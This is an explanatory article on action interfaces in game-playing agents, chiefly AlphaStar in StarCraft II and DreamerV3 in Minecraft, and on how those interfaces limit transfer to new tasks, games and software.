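# Agents trained in Minecraft and StarCraft: how their action interfaces affect transfer to new tasks, games and software

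## What is an action interface, and what counts as transfer?

An action interface is the set of actions an agent can output, together with the rules that turn each action into an effect in a game or program. People design it before training starts, and designs vary widely. AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, sends commands through a programming interface. DreamerV3, a learning algorithm best known for finding diamonds in the building game Minecraft, plays with a simplified set of moves. VPT, OpenAI's Minecraft agent, presses keys and moves a mouse as a person would. Such agents rarely play anything except the game they trained in. One proposed explanation is the interface, since an agent that can only output StarCraft commands cannot type into a spreadsheet, and another is that nobody trained these agents on anything else.

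### Two games and a control loop

Minecraft, which the Swedish studio Mojang released in 2011, puts the player in a world of cubic blocks that the game generates as the player explores. The player breaks blocks, collects materials and crafts them into tools, and better tools give access to rarer materials. The game has no required goal, so researchers choose their own. They often choose obtaining a diamond because the player must first make a long series of tools.

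The usual match in StarCraft II, which Blizzard released in 2010, is between two players. Each gathers minerals and gas, constructs production buildings and raises an army, and a player wins by eliminating all of the opponent's buildings (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017, *StarCraft II*). Players typically see only the parts of the map where they have units. A match lasts from a few minutes to an hour, and a choice of building in the first minutes can matter much later.

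An agent plays either game in a loop. At each time step $t$ it receives an observation $o_t$, such as a screen image or a list of units. Its policy $\pi$, usually a neural network, maps what the agent has observed so far to a probability for each possible action, and the agent draws one:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_t), \qquad a_t \in \mathcal{A}.$$

The game carries out $a_t$ and returns the next observation. Designers build the network's outputs around $\mathcal{A}$, the part of the interface exposed to the network, so a policy cannot produce an action outside $\mathcal{A}$, however well it has learned the game.

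Two training methods recur in this field, reinforcement learning and behavioural cloning. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns by trial and error, adjusting its policy to raise the expected sum of rewards, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t r_t]$. In StarCraft II, the reward may come only at the end of a match, as 1 for a win, 0 for a tie or −1 for a loss. Behavioural cloning needs no reward because it is supervised learning on recorded play. Given pairs $(o_i, a_i)$ of what a person saw and did, training raises $\sum_i \log \pi(a_i \mid o_i)$, the total log-probability that the policy assigns to the person's actions. The main weakness of behavioural cloning, according to Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, is that errors compound. Small errors lead the agent into situations that the recordings don't cover, where it makes larger ones.

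The interface affects the two methods differently. Reinforcement learning explores by trying actions from $\mathcal{A}$, so the search takes a long time when $\mathcal{A}$ is a large set of tiny actions. Behavioural cloning needs recordings whose actions belong to $\mathcal{A}$. Human play produces key presses and mouse movements, so a designer who chooses different actions has to translate the recordings into those actions.

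### Levels of interface

*Game-TARS* (2025), a paper by Zihao Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company ByteDance, includes a taxonomy of the actions that computer-operating agents use. At the top are calls to tools and code, such as `Search(query)` or `Run(script)`. Below them come operations on a graphical interface, such as dragging from one screen position to another. At the bottom are movements of the mouse and presses of its buttons and of keys. The taxonomy has no row for macro actions, single commands that stand for a sequence of inputs, and games use these a great deal. With that row added, the levels look like this:

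| Level | Example | Effect | Where the command has meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game API or code | `select_rect(...)` in StarCraft II | Selects the units inside a rectangle | One game |
| Macro action | "craft a pickaxe" | Performs the whole series of crafting inputs | Usually one game |
| On-screen click | `LeftDouble(x, y)` | Double-clicks at a point on the screen | Most programs with a visible pointer |
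| Device-level action | `mouseMove(dx, dy)` | Moves the mouse by a given distance | Any program that takes mouse input |

A game API is a programming interface that lets software read a game's state and send it commands without using the screen, keyboard or mouse. The first two rows of the table overlap because "API" describes how a command reaches the game, while "macro" describes how much the command accomplishes. For example, to send a selected unit across the map, a StarCraft II player presses M, may hold Shift to queue the order, and clicks a destination. Vinyals and colleagues merged those inputs into one command, `move_screen(queued, screen)`, which is sent through the API and is also a small macro.

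The two lower rows are easier to confuse. A click at coordinates requires a pointer that can move to a chosen spot. This works in Minecraft's crafting menu, but while the player is walking around, the mouse turns the camera by an amount that depends on how far the mouse moves. The ByteDance researchers also object that on-screen actions depend on the operating system. For example, their taxonomy lists `PressHome()`, which makes sense on a phone.

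An interface is part of the agent's design, and one game can have several. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 34 browser games under two interfaces. Some models emitted general computer commands such as `press_key(key)`. Others chose from commands written for the particular game, such as `move_forward()` or `weapon_fire()`, which a fixed parser then converted into key and mouse events. The game received the same kinds of event either way, but the second interface is still task-specific, meaning that its commands work in only one game or program.

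The conversion can also be learned. *OpenHA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Minecraft agents in which a large model picks an abstract action such as "go forward", and a smaller, separately trained network turns it into keyboard and mouse input. The smaller network can limit performance if it executes good decisions badly. When the paper compared several kinds of abstract action in Minecraft, the best one depended on the task. *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) goes further by giving one agent the union of several action sets, $\mathcal{A} = \bigcup_x \mathcal{A}_x$, each with its own controller, and letting the agent choose which level of action to use at every step.

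Device-level actions come closest to a universal vocabulary, but the same action can do different things in different programs. The space bar makes a Minecraft character jump and types a space in a text document. *Game-TARS* reports that its model might press Space to jump, as it had learned to do, even when its instructions assigned jumping to the up arrow. An agent that uses the same keyboard in a new program still has to find out what the keys do there.

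### Kinds of transfer

"Transfer" covers several achievements of very unequal difficulty. In every case there is a further question, whether the agent received any training in the new setting. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call a test zero-shot when the policy gets no additional training in the test environments and no data from them. Formally, they give each level or task a context $c$, train on one set of contexts $C_{\text{train}}$ and measure the expected return $R$ on another. The difference,

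$$R(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - R(\pi, C_{\text{test}}),$$

is the generalisation gap. A small gap can mislead, since a policy that acts at random does equally badly everywhere and has a gap of about zero, so the test score itself has to accompany it.

The least demanding kind of transfer is to new tasks in the same game. The controls and the world stay the same and only the goal changes, say from chopping wood to hunting sheep. In Minecraft, He and colleagues report results on more than 800 tasks after training on 30, but the model had also learned from recordings of Minecraft play in earlier stages, so the transfer is smaller than those numbers suggest. To attempt a new task zero-shot, an agent needs some way to receive the new goal. If a policy learned to maximise a single reward and has no input for instructions, its designers would have to train it further on the new reward.

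The next step is transfer to new maps or rules. In a standard test on Procgen, a set of simple games that generate their own levels, an agent trains on 200 fixed levels of a game for 25 million steps, then plays the full range of levels without more practice. New terrain is routine in Minecraft because each new world can start from a random seed. StarCraft II players compete on maps that people designed, so testing an agent on an unfamiliar map is a more deliberate choice. A rule change differs from a new map because a familiar command may have an unfamiliar result. An agent that fails such a test might still succeed after a little more practice, which would be adaptation with further training.

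In an unseen game, the images, the goals and usually the controls all change together. It matters a lot whether an agent plays the new game zero-shot or is first trained further on it, and this difference is easy to miss. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022) trained a model on 41 Atari games, then evaluated it on five held-out games by fine-tuning it, or training it further, on each one. *Game-TARS*, by contrast, tested its agent on browser games absent from its training.

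Desktop software is furthest from the games used in training. The agent faces windows and text, and its goal is a request such as "rename this file" instead of a score. A zero-shot test would give such a request to an agent that had only ever played games. Such tests are rarer than they may seem. *Game-TARS*, for example, includes recordings of people doing ordinary computer tasks, such as booking flights and managing files, in its later training, so success at those tasks would partly reflect that training.

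In Kirk and colleagues' framework, the context may change the images, rules and rewards, but the action set $\mathcal{A}$ stays fixed. This assumption normally holds for new tasks and maps, but a task-specific interface breaks it when the agent moves to another game or a desktop program. Minecraft has no `select_rect` command, so a StarCraft policy that outputs it has an undefined zero-shot score there rather than a low one. Engineers could translate between the two sets of commands, if a sensible translation exists, or replace the network's outputs and retrain it, but retraining means the test is no longer zero-shot. Zero-shot transfer between programs therefore requires a common set of actions, though how much that helps an agent has to be tested.

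### Reusing a method and transferring an agent

Much of the confusion about "general" game agents arises because "general" can describe either a training method or a trained policy. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, distinguishes between reusing an algorithm, which means running the same learning procedure in a new game to train a new policy, and transferring an agent, which means using an already trained policy, with its learned weights, somewhere new.

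DreamerV3 is the standard example of the first. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) ran it on more than 150 tasks in eight domains, from robot control to Atari, with one configuration. This is an achievement because reinforcement learning usually has to be retuned for each new domain. But the Minecraft agents learned from scratch. They used nothing that other agents had learned from Atari, and nothing they learned about diamonds was carried over to other domains. Similarly, DQN, DeepMind's earlier Atari algorithm, reached superhuman scores in many games with a separate training run for each.

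A task-specific interface hardly matters for this sort of generality, because every new agent gets a new network and the designers can give it whatever outputs the new game requires. The interface becomes a problem only when someone wants to reuse the trained weights.

Playing many games with one set of weights does not count as transfer if the network trained on all of them. *A Generalist Agent* (2022) introduced Gato, a single network that controlled robots, handled language and matched or beat the average human score in 23 Atari games. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* reports 126% of human-level performance across its 41 games. Both results come from games the network had trained on. They show that one policy can have many skills at once, but not how well it would play a new game.

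### The claim about task-specific interfaces

*Game-TARS*, a paper by ByteDance researchers, argues against task-specific interfaces. It says that traditional agents, such as those for Minecraft and StarCraft, "typically operate on a predefined, task-specific action space", and that tying actions so closely to the environment and task "severely constrains the model's generality and scalability". Each new game or application needs a redefined action set, new software to connect the agent to the program and newly annotated data, and the paper argues that this labour impedes generalisation to open-ended settings.

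"Predefined" adds little to the argument, since the proposed alternative, three operations for moving the mouse, clicking it and pressing keys, is predefined too. The argument depends on "task-specific", which the passage uses to make two claims. The first, that task-specific interfaces require more human work per game, is hard to dispute. The second is that a policy with a task-specific interface generalises worse than the same policy would with a keyboard and mouse. This could be false even if the first claim is true, and testing it properly would mean changing the interface while holding the training games, data and model fixed.

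The passage's examples are a poor test of this claim. It cites AlphaStar for StarCraft, and VPT and DreamerV3 for Minecraft, as though all three had the same problem, but only AlphaStar issues commands through a game API. DreamerV3 uses simplified actions specific to Minecraft, and VPT uses a keyboard and mouse. The paper acknowledges this later, when it describes VPT's interface as in line with its own and adds that VPT was trained only in Minecraft. If VPT fails to transfer to other games, the lack of a keyboard and mouse cannot be the reason.

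## How does AlphaStar see and act in StarCraft II?

AlphaStar receives the state of a StarCraft II game as a list of units and issues commands that refer to entries in that list. It doesn't see an image of the screen or press keys. DeepMind's first interface was much closer to what a person uses, and the two designs pose quite different learning problems within the same game.

### The 2017 learning environment

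In 2017 DeepMind and Blizzard released the StarCraft II Learning Environment, a set of tools for training agents on the game. Vinyals and colleagues gave agents "feature layers" instead of the picture that players see. Each layer is a grid of numbers that records one property of the scene, such as unit type, hit points or ownership, at each spot. A detailed set of layers covers the part of the map in view, and a coarser set covers the minimap, the small overview in the corner of the screen. To check that the layers did not badly handicap a player, the researchers played from them and found that 64 by 64 cells were enough for a person to pick out and control small units.

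For actions, the environment offers about 300 functions with 13 types of argument, ranging from a yes-or-no choice to a point on the screen. An action is a function identifier $a^0$ followed by whatever arguments that function needs:

$$a = (a^0, a^1, \ldots, a^L).$$

One of these functions, `move_screen`, combines two key presses and a click. Like a person, the agent still selects units in a separate step, drawing a box with `select_rect` before it gives an order. Some functions can't be used at a given moment (an agent can't move units if it has selected none), so the environment also sends a list of the currently legal ones. Vinyals and colleagues estimate that there are roughly $10^8$ possible actions.

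The team deliberately kept the agent's actions close to a human player's, while some other StarCraft interfaces of the time let software command every unit individually. They argued that agents learn more easily from recorded games when their actions resemble the player's, and that commanding every unit individually would take an unrealistic number of actions per minute. They also planned to add the game's real pixels to the agent's observations later. The first agents they trained with this interface made no significant progress on the full game.

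### From a unit list to a command

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) presented AlphaStar, an agent that played the full game very well using a different interface. The game's "raw interface" gives AlphaStar a list of up to 512 entities, mostly units and buildings. Each entry includes attributes such as the entity's type, owner, position, health, remaining weapon cooldown and current orders. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023), a later benchmark for learning StarCraft II from recorded games, describes this interface in the most detail and counts 43 numbers per unit. The interface also provides map grids of 128 by 128 cells, which show terrain height, visibility and where units can walk, and totals such as the minerals in stock.

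The list gives AlphaStar each unit's exact health as a number, so it doesn't have to spot a damaged unit in a crowd as a person would. The fog of war still applies, so the list leaves out enemy units that the agent's own units can't see. But Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the interface shows some things that people must infer or remember, such as weapon cooldowns and units standing behind other units.

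An AlphaStar action specifies what to do, which units should do it, where, and how long the agent will wait before it looks at the game again. The researchers estimate that combining several hundred action types with the many possible groups of units, a 256 by 256 grid of target locations and a range of waiting times gives about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step.

No network can have a separate output for each of them. AlphaStar builds its action piece by piece, and each piece depends on the ones before it. In Mathieu and colleagues' version, which improves on the original network, an action has seven arguments, and the agent samples them in this order: function, delay, queued, repeat, unit_tags, target_unit_tag and world. In symbols, with $s_t$ for what the agent has observed,

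$$\pi(a_t \mid s_t) = \prod_{i=1}^{7} \pi\left(a_t^{i} \mid a_t^{1}, \ldots, a_t^{i-1}, s_t\right).$$

AlphaStar chooses the function first because that choice determines which other arguments matter. For example, a repair order needs a target unit, while a camera move needs a location.

AlphaStar selects units with a pointer network, which scores every entry in its input list of units and picks one. An ordinary output layer has a fixed set of options, but the units in a match change constantly as players build and lose them. Because the pointer network outputs a position in the list, it can select a unit that did not exist a minute earlier. To select a group, the agent samples from the network 64 times in a row, and each pick takes the earlier ones into account. Mathieu and colleagues remark that unit_tags, the argument that lists the selected units, is in effect 64 arguments.

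### Sending five marines to a point

Suppose a player wants to send five marines, basic infantry units, to a spot on the map. If the marines are on screen and close together, the player drags a box around them with the mouse, presses M and clicks the destination. If another unit is standing among them, the box selects it too and the player has to deselect it. If the marines are off screen, the player first has to move the camera.

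In the 2017 environment this takes two commands, `select_rect` and then `move_screen`, while AlphaStar needs only one. The table gives an example with invented list positions and coordinates.

| Argument | AlphaStar's value | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| function | Move to a point | Presses M |
| delay | 8 game steps, about 0.36 seconds | Decides when to look again |
| queued | No | Leaves Shift alone |
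| repeat | Once | Gives the order once |
| unit_tags | Entries 14, 15, 18, 22 and 31 | Drags a box around the marines |
| target_unit_tag | Unused | Nothing |
| world | (140, 96) | Clicks the destination |

Software then translates the list positions into the game's own identifiers, called tags. *Rethinking of AlphaStar* (Liu, 2021) gives 8942387201 as an example. According to SC2API's *sc2::ActionRaw Struct Reference*, the raw command that reaches the game consists of an ability, a list of unit tags and a target, which can be a unit, a position or nothing.

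AlphaStar acts without a mouse pointer. It can select five marines in a single action whether they are scattered across the map or in a tight group, and it can pick exactly those five out of a crowd.

### The parts that depend on a unit list

AlphaStar's network has three input sections, a memory in the middle and a series of outputs. Several of these parts depend on a list of units, which would be missing in a game that provides only a picture. The transformer that reads the list would receive no input, and the pointer network and the similar component that picks a target unit would have no entries to choose from. The scatter connections, which place the network's encoding of each unit at that unit's location on the map grid, would have no encodings to place.

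Other parts could still run, but their output would be close to meaningless. The part that reads the map is a convolutional network, a type that works well on images in general, but this one learned from grids showing things like "creep", the organic matter that one of StarCraft's alien races spreads over the ground. The function output would still choose among several hundred StarCraft orders.

The memory is the best candidate for reuse because it processes only the encodings that the input sections produce. It is an LSTM, a network that carries information forward from one step to the next. An engineer could copy its weights into an agent for another game and train new input and output sections around it. The AlphaStar paper reports no such experiment, so it is unclear whether this would work better than training from scratch.

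AlphaStar would be easier to transfer to another strategy game with its own unit list, because the same architecture would fit. The trained weights would still be a poor match, since they encode what a StarCraft marine is and can do.

### Limits modelled on human players

A program that reads lists and sends direct commands can act far faster than a person. DeepMind therefore restricted AlphaStar in three ways, after consulting professional players and Blizzard staff.

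The first restriction is a virtual camera covering a rectangle of 32 by 20 game units. For enemy units that are visible but outside this rectangle, AlphaStar receives only the owner, the position and a basic display status. Moving the camera takes an action, and certain orders, such as constructing a building, work only inside the view. But AlphaStar can select its own units anywhere on the map.

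In live play, AlphaStar takes about 110 milliseconds to act on an observation. It also decides in advance when to observe the game next, on average 370 milliseconds ahead, so it may respond late to unexpected events.

The last restriction is a cap of 22 actions in any five seconds, not counting duplicates. That works out at 264 a minute, but this is not equivalent to 264 APM, the actions per minute that StarCraft II reports. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains in a footnote that one agent action can combine a selection, an ability and a target, which the game may count as three. Camera movements count towards the agent's cap but not towards APM.

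DeepMind measured how some of these limits affected performance. Among agents trained only to imitate people, the version with the camera won 87% of its games against the game's built-in "Elite" opponent, and the version without it won 96%. The researchers tested the action cap in shorter training runs on a single map with a single pairing of races. The agent with the standard cap reached an Elo rating of 1,540 (Elo is a scale of playing strength, as in chess). Both tighter and looser caps lowered the rating. The researchers suggest that an agent allowed more actions may focus on perfecting small manoeuvres instead of learning varied strategies.

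Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional player who advised the project, noticed something similar. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, he calls the style before the limits "a little bit degenerate", with a single perfectly executed attack often deciding the game. So details of an interface can change the strategy an agent learns, even when the available commands stay the same.

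### Training and ratings

DeepMind began by training AlphaStar to imitate people. It used 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, then 16,000 games won by much stronger players. The raw interface converts these recordings into the same commands that the agent uses, so the training data contained no key presses or mouse movements.

DeepMind then trained the agents with reinforcement learning, using the result of each match as the reward. Random exploration would almost never find a good long-term plan in such a large space of actions, so DeepMind used human play to guide the agents throughout. It penalized them for departing from the imitation policy, and in part of their training it gave them extra reward for following the order of construction from a human game.

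AlphaStar's agents trained against a "league" of other agents. An agent that only plays its latest self can cycle between strategies, forgetting how to beat one as it learns to beat another. The league therefore kept old versions as opponents and added "exploiters", agents trained to find weaknesses in the main ones. Twelve agents trained at once, each on 32 of Google's specialised TPU chips for 44 days, and each played up to 16,000 matches in parallel.

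DeepMind then entered AlphaStar anonymously on Battle.net, Blizzard's online matchmaking service, with a separate network for each of the game's three races. The final agents earned ratings of 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg. All three ratings are at Grandmaster level, the top league, and above 99.8% of ranked players on the European server. Each rating is based on 30 games. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that AlphaStar won 61 of the 90 games. The imitation-only agents averaged 3,699, better than 84% of players, so a large part of the skill came from human recordings.

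### The dispute over fairness

In December 2018, an earlier version of AlphaStar beat two professionals, Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each under looser rules. It was not limited to a camera view, and DeepMind restricted its actions less. A prototype with a limited camera lost a follow-up game to Komincz.

Critics objected that AlphaStar had won its first matches through superhuman speed. Korzekwa (2019) examined the replays in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. In the second game against Komincz, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute and Komincz 270. But Komincz's fastest bursts came early and consisted largely of switching between groups of units without giving them orders, while AlphaStar's came in battle, where every command counted. In 15 matches between professionals, Korzekwa found no clear case of a person sustaining more than about 400 to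 450 useful actions per minute over five seconds of combat. In the games AlphaStar won against Komincz, its lowest peak was just under 500. Korzekwa admits that deciding which actions were useful took a lot of judgement, but the gap is large, and the critics have the better case on these first matches.

The Grandmaster version is harder to judge. Wünsch said that its control "doesn't feel superhuman" and that it was better than people in some respects and worse in others. He is an expert but hardly independent, since he helped set the limits and co-authored the paper. Some outside evidence supports his view. In online games that players attributed to the restricted AlphaStar, Korzekwa saw peaks of no more than 380 actions per minute, none of them in combat.

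Liu was not persuaded. In the published Protoss games, AlphaStar took fewer actions per minute than its opponents (200 against 247) but more effective ones (182 against 154), because people waste many more clicks. Leaving out camera movements, Liu puts AlphaStar's lead in effective actions at 58%. This is a rough estimate, because Liu multiplied each side's effective rate by its overall share of non-camera actions instead of counting effective non-camera actions directly.

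Liu also calls the camera "fake". Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun that AlphaStar can't act outside its camera view, but the paper describes a weaker limit, under which the agent can select its units and give many kinds of order outside that view. Vinyals and colleagues reply that AlphaStar does not seem to exploit these extra abilities, because it learned its habits from people. Vinyals also estimated that when AlphaStar "clicks" on a location, it is accurate to within about half a medium-sized unit, which seems close to human precision. However, it selects units from a list, so it can't grab the wrong one from a pile of overlapping units, as a person easily might.

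AlphaStar's interface also made it recognizable to players. According to Scientific American, players who studied replays from the suspected accounts noticed actions that would be extremely difficult for a person. Korzekwa adds that the suspected AlphaStar never used control groups, the keyboard shortcuts that every serious player relies on to reselect units but that AlphaStar did not need.

Liu's other complaint, which bears more directly on generality, is that DeepMind replaced the 2017 problem with an easier one by switching to the raw interface. To test this, Liu trained a small AlphaStar-like agent to build up a workforce at the start of a match. The agent improved quickly with raw commands. With human-style commands, which required it to move the camera and select a unit before giving an order, it barely learned anything, even with three times as much training. The experiment is small,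 and it may have favoured raw commands because the published comparisons of training settings used only those. Still, the result makes sense, since trial and error takes longer when each order needs several correct steps.

Even perfectly fair limits would not have made AlphaStar more transferable, because the camera, the delays and the cap only restrict how much it can see and do at a given moment. Its actions would still be StarCraft orders given to StarCraft units.

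### What DeepMind expected to carry over

Vinyals and colleagues describe AlphaStar's methods as general. They write that its reinforcement learning algorithm can be applied to any reinforcement learning environment, its league training to any multiplayer game, and its network components to any domain whose observations combine images, lists and sets. They also note that imitation needs a large supply of human demonstrations, and that the statistics AlphaStar used to describe human strategies required knowledge of StarCraft.

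They say that AlphaStar's way of splitting a command into a function and its arguments would also work in "any domain which defines a similar API". DeepMind likewise wrote that it expected "these methods" to be applicable to many other domains. Neither text claims that the trained AlphaStar could play another game.

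## How was Minecraft simplified for DreamerV3?

DreamerV3 plays Minecraft by choosing one of 25 commands at each step, and some of those commands craft a whole item at once. Minecraft researchers had used shortcuts like this for years because trial and error works better when the agent has to get fewer inputs right, as with Liu's small StarCraft agent.

### Why the normal controls are hard to learn

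To collect a log, a player faces a tree and holds down the left mouse button for about three seconds. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, use this to show how hard exploration becomes with a mouse and keyboard. At 20 actions per second, a log takes 60 attack actions in a row. If an untrained policy attacks half the time, its chance of attacking on 60 consecutive steps is

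$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{60} \approx 10^{-18}.$$

If the agent releases the button early, it loses its progress on the block, so it has to hold the button down until the block breaks. Such a policy would need about $2^{61}$ steps on average to get its first log, which is more than three billion years of play. A log is only the first item on the way to a diamond.

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) give an even smaller probability in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, the *Nature* version of the DreamerV3 paper. They assume that the untrained policy picks evenly among 25 actions and that breaking a block of wood takes 400 steps, so the probability is $(1/25)^{400}$, or about $10^{-560}$. The 400 looks too high, because they also say that breaking a block takes a few seconds, and 400 steps would last 20 seconds at 20 steps per second. With 60 steps, or three seconds,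 the probability is about $10^{-84}$, which is still far too small for the untrained policy to succeed by chance.

Crafting is the other obstacle. A person opens a menu and drags an ingredient to a particular slot, or looks the item up in a recipe book. Both methods take many small mouse movements, and an agent gets no reward until the item appears. According to Baker and colleagues, earlier Minecraft work avoided both problems by running at a lower frame rate and giving agents macros for crafting and attacking.

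### MineRL's single-step commands

Many of these projects used MineRL, a software package for training agents in Minecraft and the basis for a series of competitions. At each step of MineRL's diamond task, the agent chooses whether to walk, jump, sneak, sprint or attack, how many degrees to turn the camera, and which item, if any, to craft, smelt, place or equip. *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* (2020), a paper on one competition entry, counts 13 discrete choices and two continuous camera angles. It also notes that an agent crafts in a single step what a person has to make in a complex menu.

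MineRL's *General Information* lists the crafting commands. `craft` makes simple things such as planks and sticks, `nearbyCraft` makes tools that require a nearby crafting table, and `nearbySmelt` turns ore into metal. According to MineRL's *Environment Handlers*, the `equip` command puts the first matching item from the inventory into the agent's hand, and does nothing if there isn't one.

*The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) describes translating human play into commands like these. The organisers recorded people using Minecraft's menus, then converted what they did there into the agents' commands, because the agents had no menus.

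*Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* (2021) went further, replacing free camera movement with a few fixed turns, dropping actions considered unnecessary and merging the rest into one list. It also noted that crafting sequences are easy to script. In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021), Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues trained an OpenAI agent to obtain any of 107 Minecraft items on command. Their curriculum concentrated practice on items whose success rate was changing. With it, the agent learned to obtain 82 of the 107 items more than 5% of the time, compared with 17 when it practised all items equally often. Hafner and colleagues credit this project with two ideas they reused, a similar action list and faster block breaking.

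MineRL later moved towards human controls. Version 1.0 replaced the `craft` and `smelt` commands with menus and a mouse, and stopped giving agents a list of their inventory by default, according to a copy of the project's release notes on ecosyste.ms. DreamerV3 uses version 0.4.4, the newest version with the crafting commands according to *Minecraft Diamond Env*, the DreamerV3 team's PyPI page for its Minecraft environment.

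### Learning inside a world model

DreamerV3 trains three neural networks together: a world model that predicts the results of actions, an actor (the policy) that chooses actions, and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. Most of its practice takes place in the world model.

At time $t$ the world model receives an observation $x_t$, which in Minecraft is an image and some numbers. It compresses this into a short code $z_t$, and keeps a running memory $h_t$ of what has happened so far:

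$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t), \qquad \hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t).$$

The last term, $\hat{z}_t$, is a prediction of the code $z_t$ from memory, without using $x_t$. Training on the agent's own recorded play brings $\hat{z}_t$ and $z_t$ closer together. It also teaches the model to reconstruct the observation and to predict the reward and whether the episode will continue. Once its predictions of the code are good, the model can run forwards without the game, using each prediction in place of the next observation.

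The actor practises in these imagined continuations. Starting from a moment in recorded play, it chooses an action, the world model predicts the next state and reward, and the actor chooses again, for 16 steps. At 20 steps per second that is less than a second of Minecraft, far too short to go from a tree to a wooden pickaxe. The critic makes up for this by estimating the reward that lies beyond the sequence. The algorithm blends predicted rewards $r_t$ with the critic's values $v_t$ into a return for each step:

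$$R^{\lambda}_t = r_t + \gamma c_t \left( (1-\lambda)\, v_{t+1} + \lambda R^{\lambda}_{t+1} \right).$$

Here $c_t$ is 0 if the episode has ended and 1 otherwise, $\gamma = 0.997$ makes later rewards count slightly less, and $\lambda = 0.95$ sets how much to rely on the imagined rewards rather than the critic. The actor becomes more likely to choose actions whose return exceeds the critic's estimate, and it gets a small bonus for being unpredictable, which keeps it exploring. In the actual game, the actor picks each action without first imagining the consequences.

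The equations show that DreamerV3's action interface is built into two networks. The actor outputs one of the available actions, and the world model takes the previous action $a_{t-1}$ as an input. Moving a trained agent to a game with different commands would mean changing both the actor's outputs and the world model's inputs. But much of what the world model learns is about the world rather than any one goal. When Hafner and colleagues removed parts of the training signal, they found that performance depended mainly on learning to reconstruct observations, and less on learning to predict rewards.

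### One configuration for more than 150 tasks

Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that researchers choose before training. They usually need retuning for a new domain, partly because success might earn a single point in one game and a million in another.

DreamerV3 reduces these differences by squashing large numbers. It applies a function called symlog to numerical inputs,

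$$\operatorname{symlog}(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x|+1),$$

which turns 1 into about 0.7 and a million into about 13.8, and it uses a related logarithmic scale for predicting rewards. The algorithm also divides returns by the range between their 5th and 95th percentiles, but only when that range is greater than 1. Without this exception, an agent that had hardly found any reward would magnify the random noise in its estimates.

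With these techniques, Hafner and colleagues used the same learning rate, loss weights and other core settings in all eight domains. They did vary the number of training updates per step of play, to suit the amount of play each benchmark allows. They trained a separate agent for each task. In the preprint, they write that world models could allow "substantial transfer between tasks", and they leave training one model on several tasks to future work.

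### The 25 actions and the rest of the setup

For Minecraft, the team replaced MineRL's form with a single list, from which the agent picks one action per step.

| Purpose | Actions |
|---|---|
| Wait | `noop` |
| Move | `forward`, `back`, `left`, `right`, `jump` |
| Look around | `turn_up`, `turn_down`, `turn_left`, `turn_right` |
| Mine or fight | `attack` |
| Place a block | `place_dirt`, `place_crafting_table`, `place_furnace` |
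| Craft or smelt | `craft_planks`, `craft_stick`, `craft_crafting_table`, `craft_wooden_pickaxe`, `craft_stone_pickaxe`, `craft_iron_pickaxe`, `craft_furnace`, `smelt_iron_ingot` |
| Hold a tool | `equip_wooden_pickaxe`, `equip_stone_pickaxe`, `equip_iron_pickaxe` |

The `jump` action also presses the forward key, because an agent that can take only one action at a time would otherwise jump in place and never get onto a block. The environment holds the jump key down for 200 milliseconds because the game sometimes doesn't register a quick tap.

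The team also sped up block breaking, so that blocks break within a few steps, depending on their material. Hafner and colleagues argue that holding a button for hundreds of steps isn't what makes Minecraft an interesting challenge. Their argument is reasonable for research on long-term planning, but someone who wants an agent to learn human controls would object.

The agent sees a first-person image of only 64 by 64 pixels. It also receives its inventory as counts of about 400 items, along with the highest count of each item so far in the episode, the item in its hand, and its health, hunger and breath. So it can tell that it has three planks without recognising a plank on the screen.

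In each episode, the agent earns 1 point the first time it obtains each of 12 items. It mines four (logs, cobblestone, iron ore and diamonds) and crafts or smelts the other eight (planks, sticks, a crafting table, a furnace, iron ingots, and pickaxes made of wood, stone and iron). MineRL's original rewards rose from 1 point for a log to 1,024 for a diamond. The DreamerV3 team added a tiny penalty for losing health and an equal reward for regaining it, but did not check whether they helped. Each episode begins in a new random world and lasts until the agent dies or reaches 36,000 steps (30 minutes).

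### How often it found diamonds

Hafner and colleagues trained ten agents for 100 million steps each, roughly 1,400 hours of play. Each run took about nine days on one GPU. All ten agents found at least one diamond, but by the end of training DreamerV3 obtained one in only 0.4% of episodes. The preprint also reports earlier experiments in which 24 of 40 agents found a diamond. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to get one.

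DreamerV3's success depended on its learning algorithm as well as the easier interface. The team tested three other reinforcement learning algorithms, IMPALA, Rainbow and PPO, in the same environment. It tuned IMPALA and Rainbow for Minecraft, and ran PPO with the same fixed settings as on every other benchmark. None of the three found a diamond. They averaged 7.1, 6.3 and 5.1 points per episode, against 9.1 for DreamerV3.

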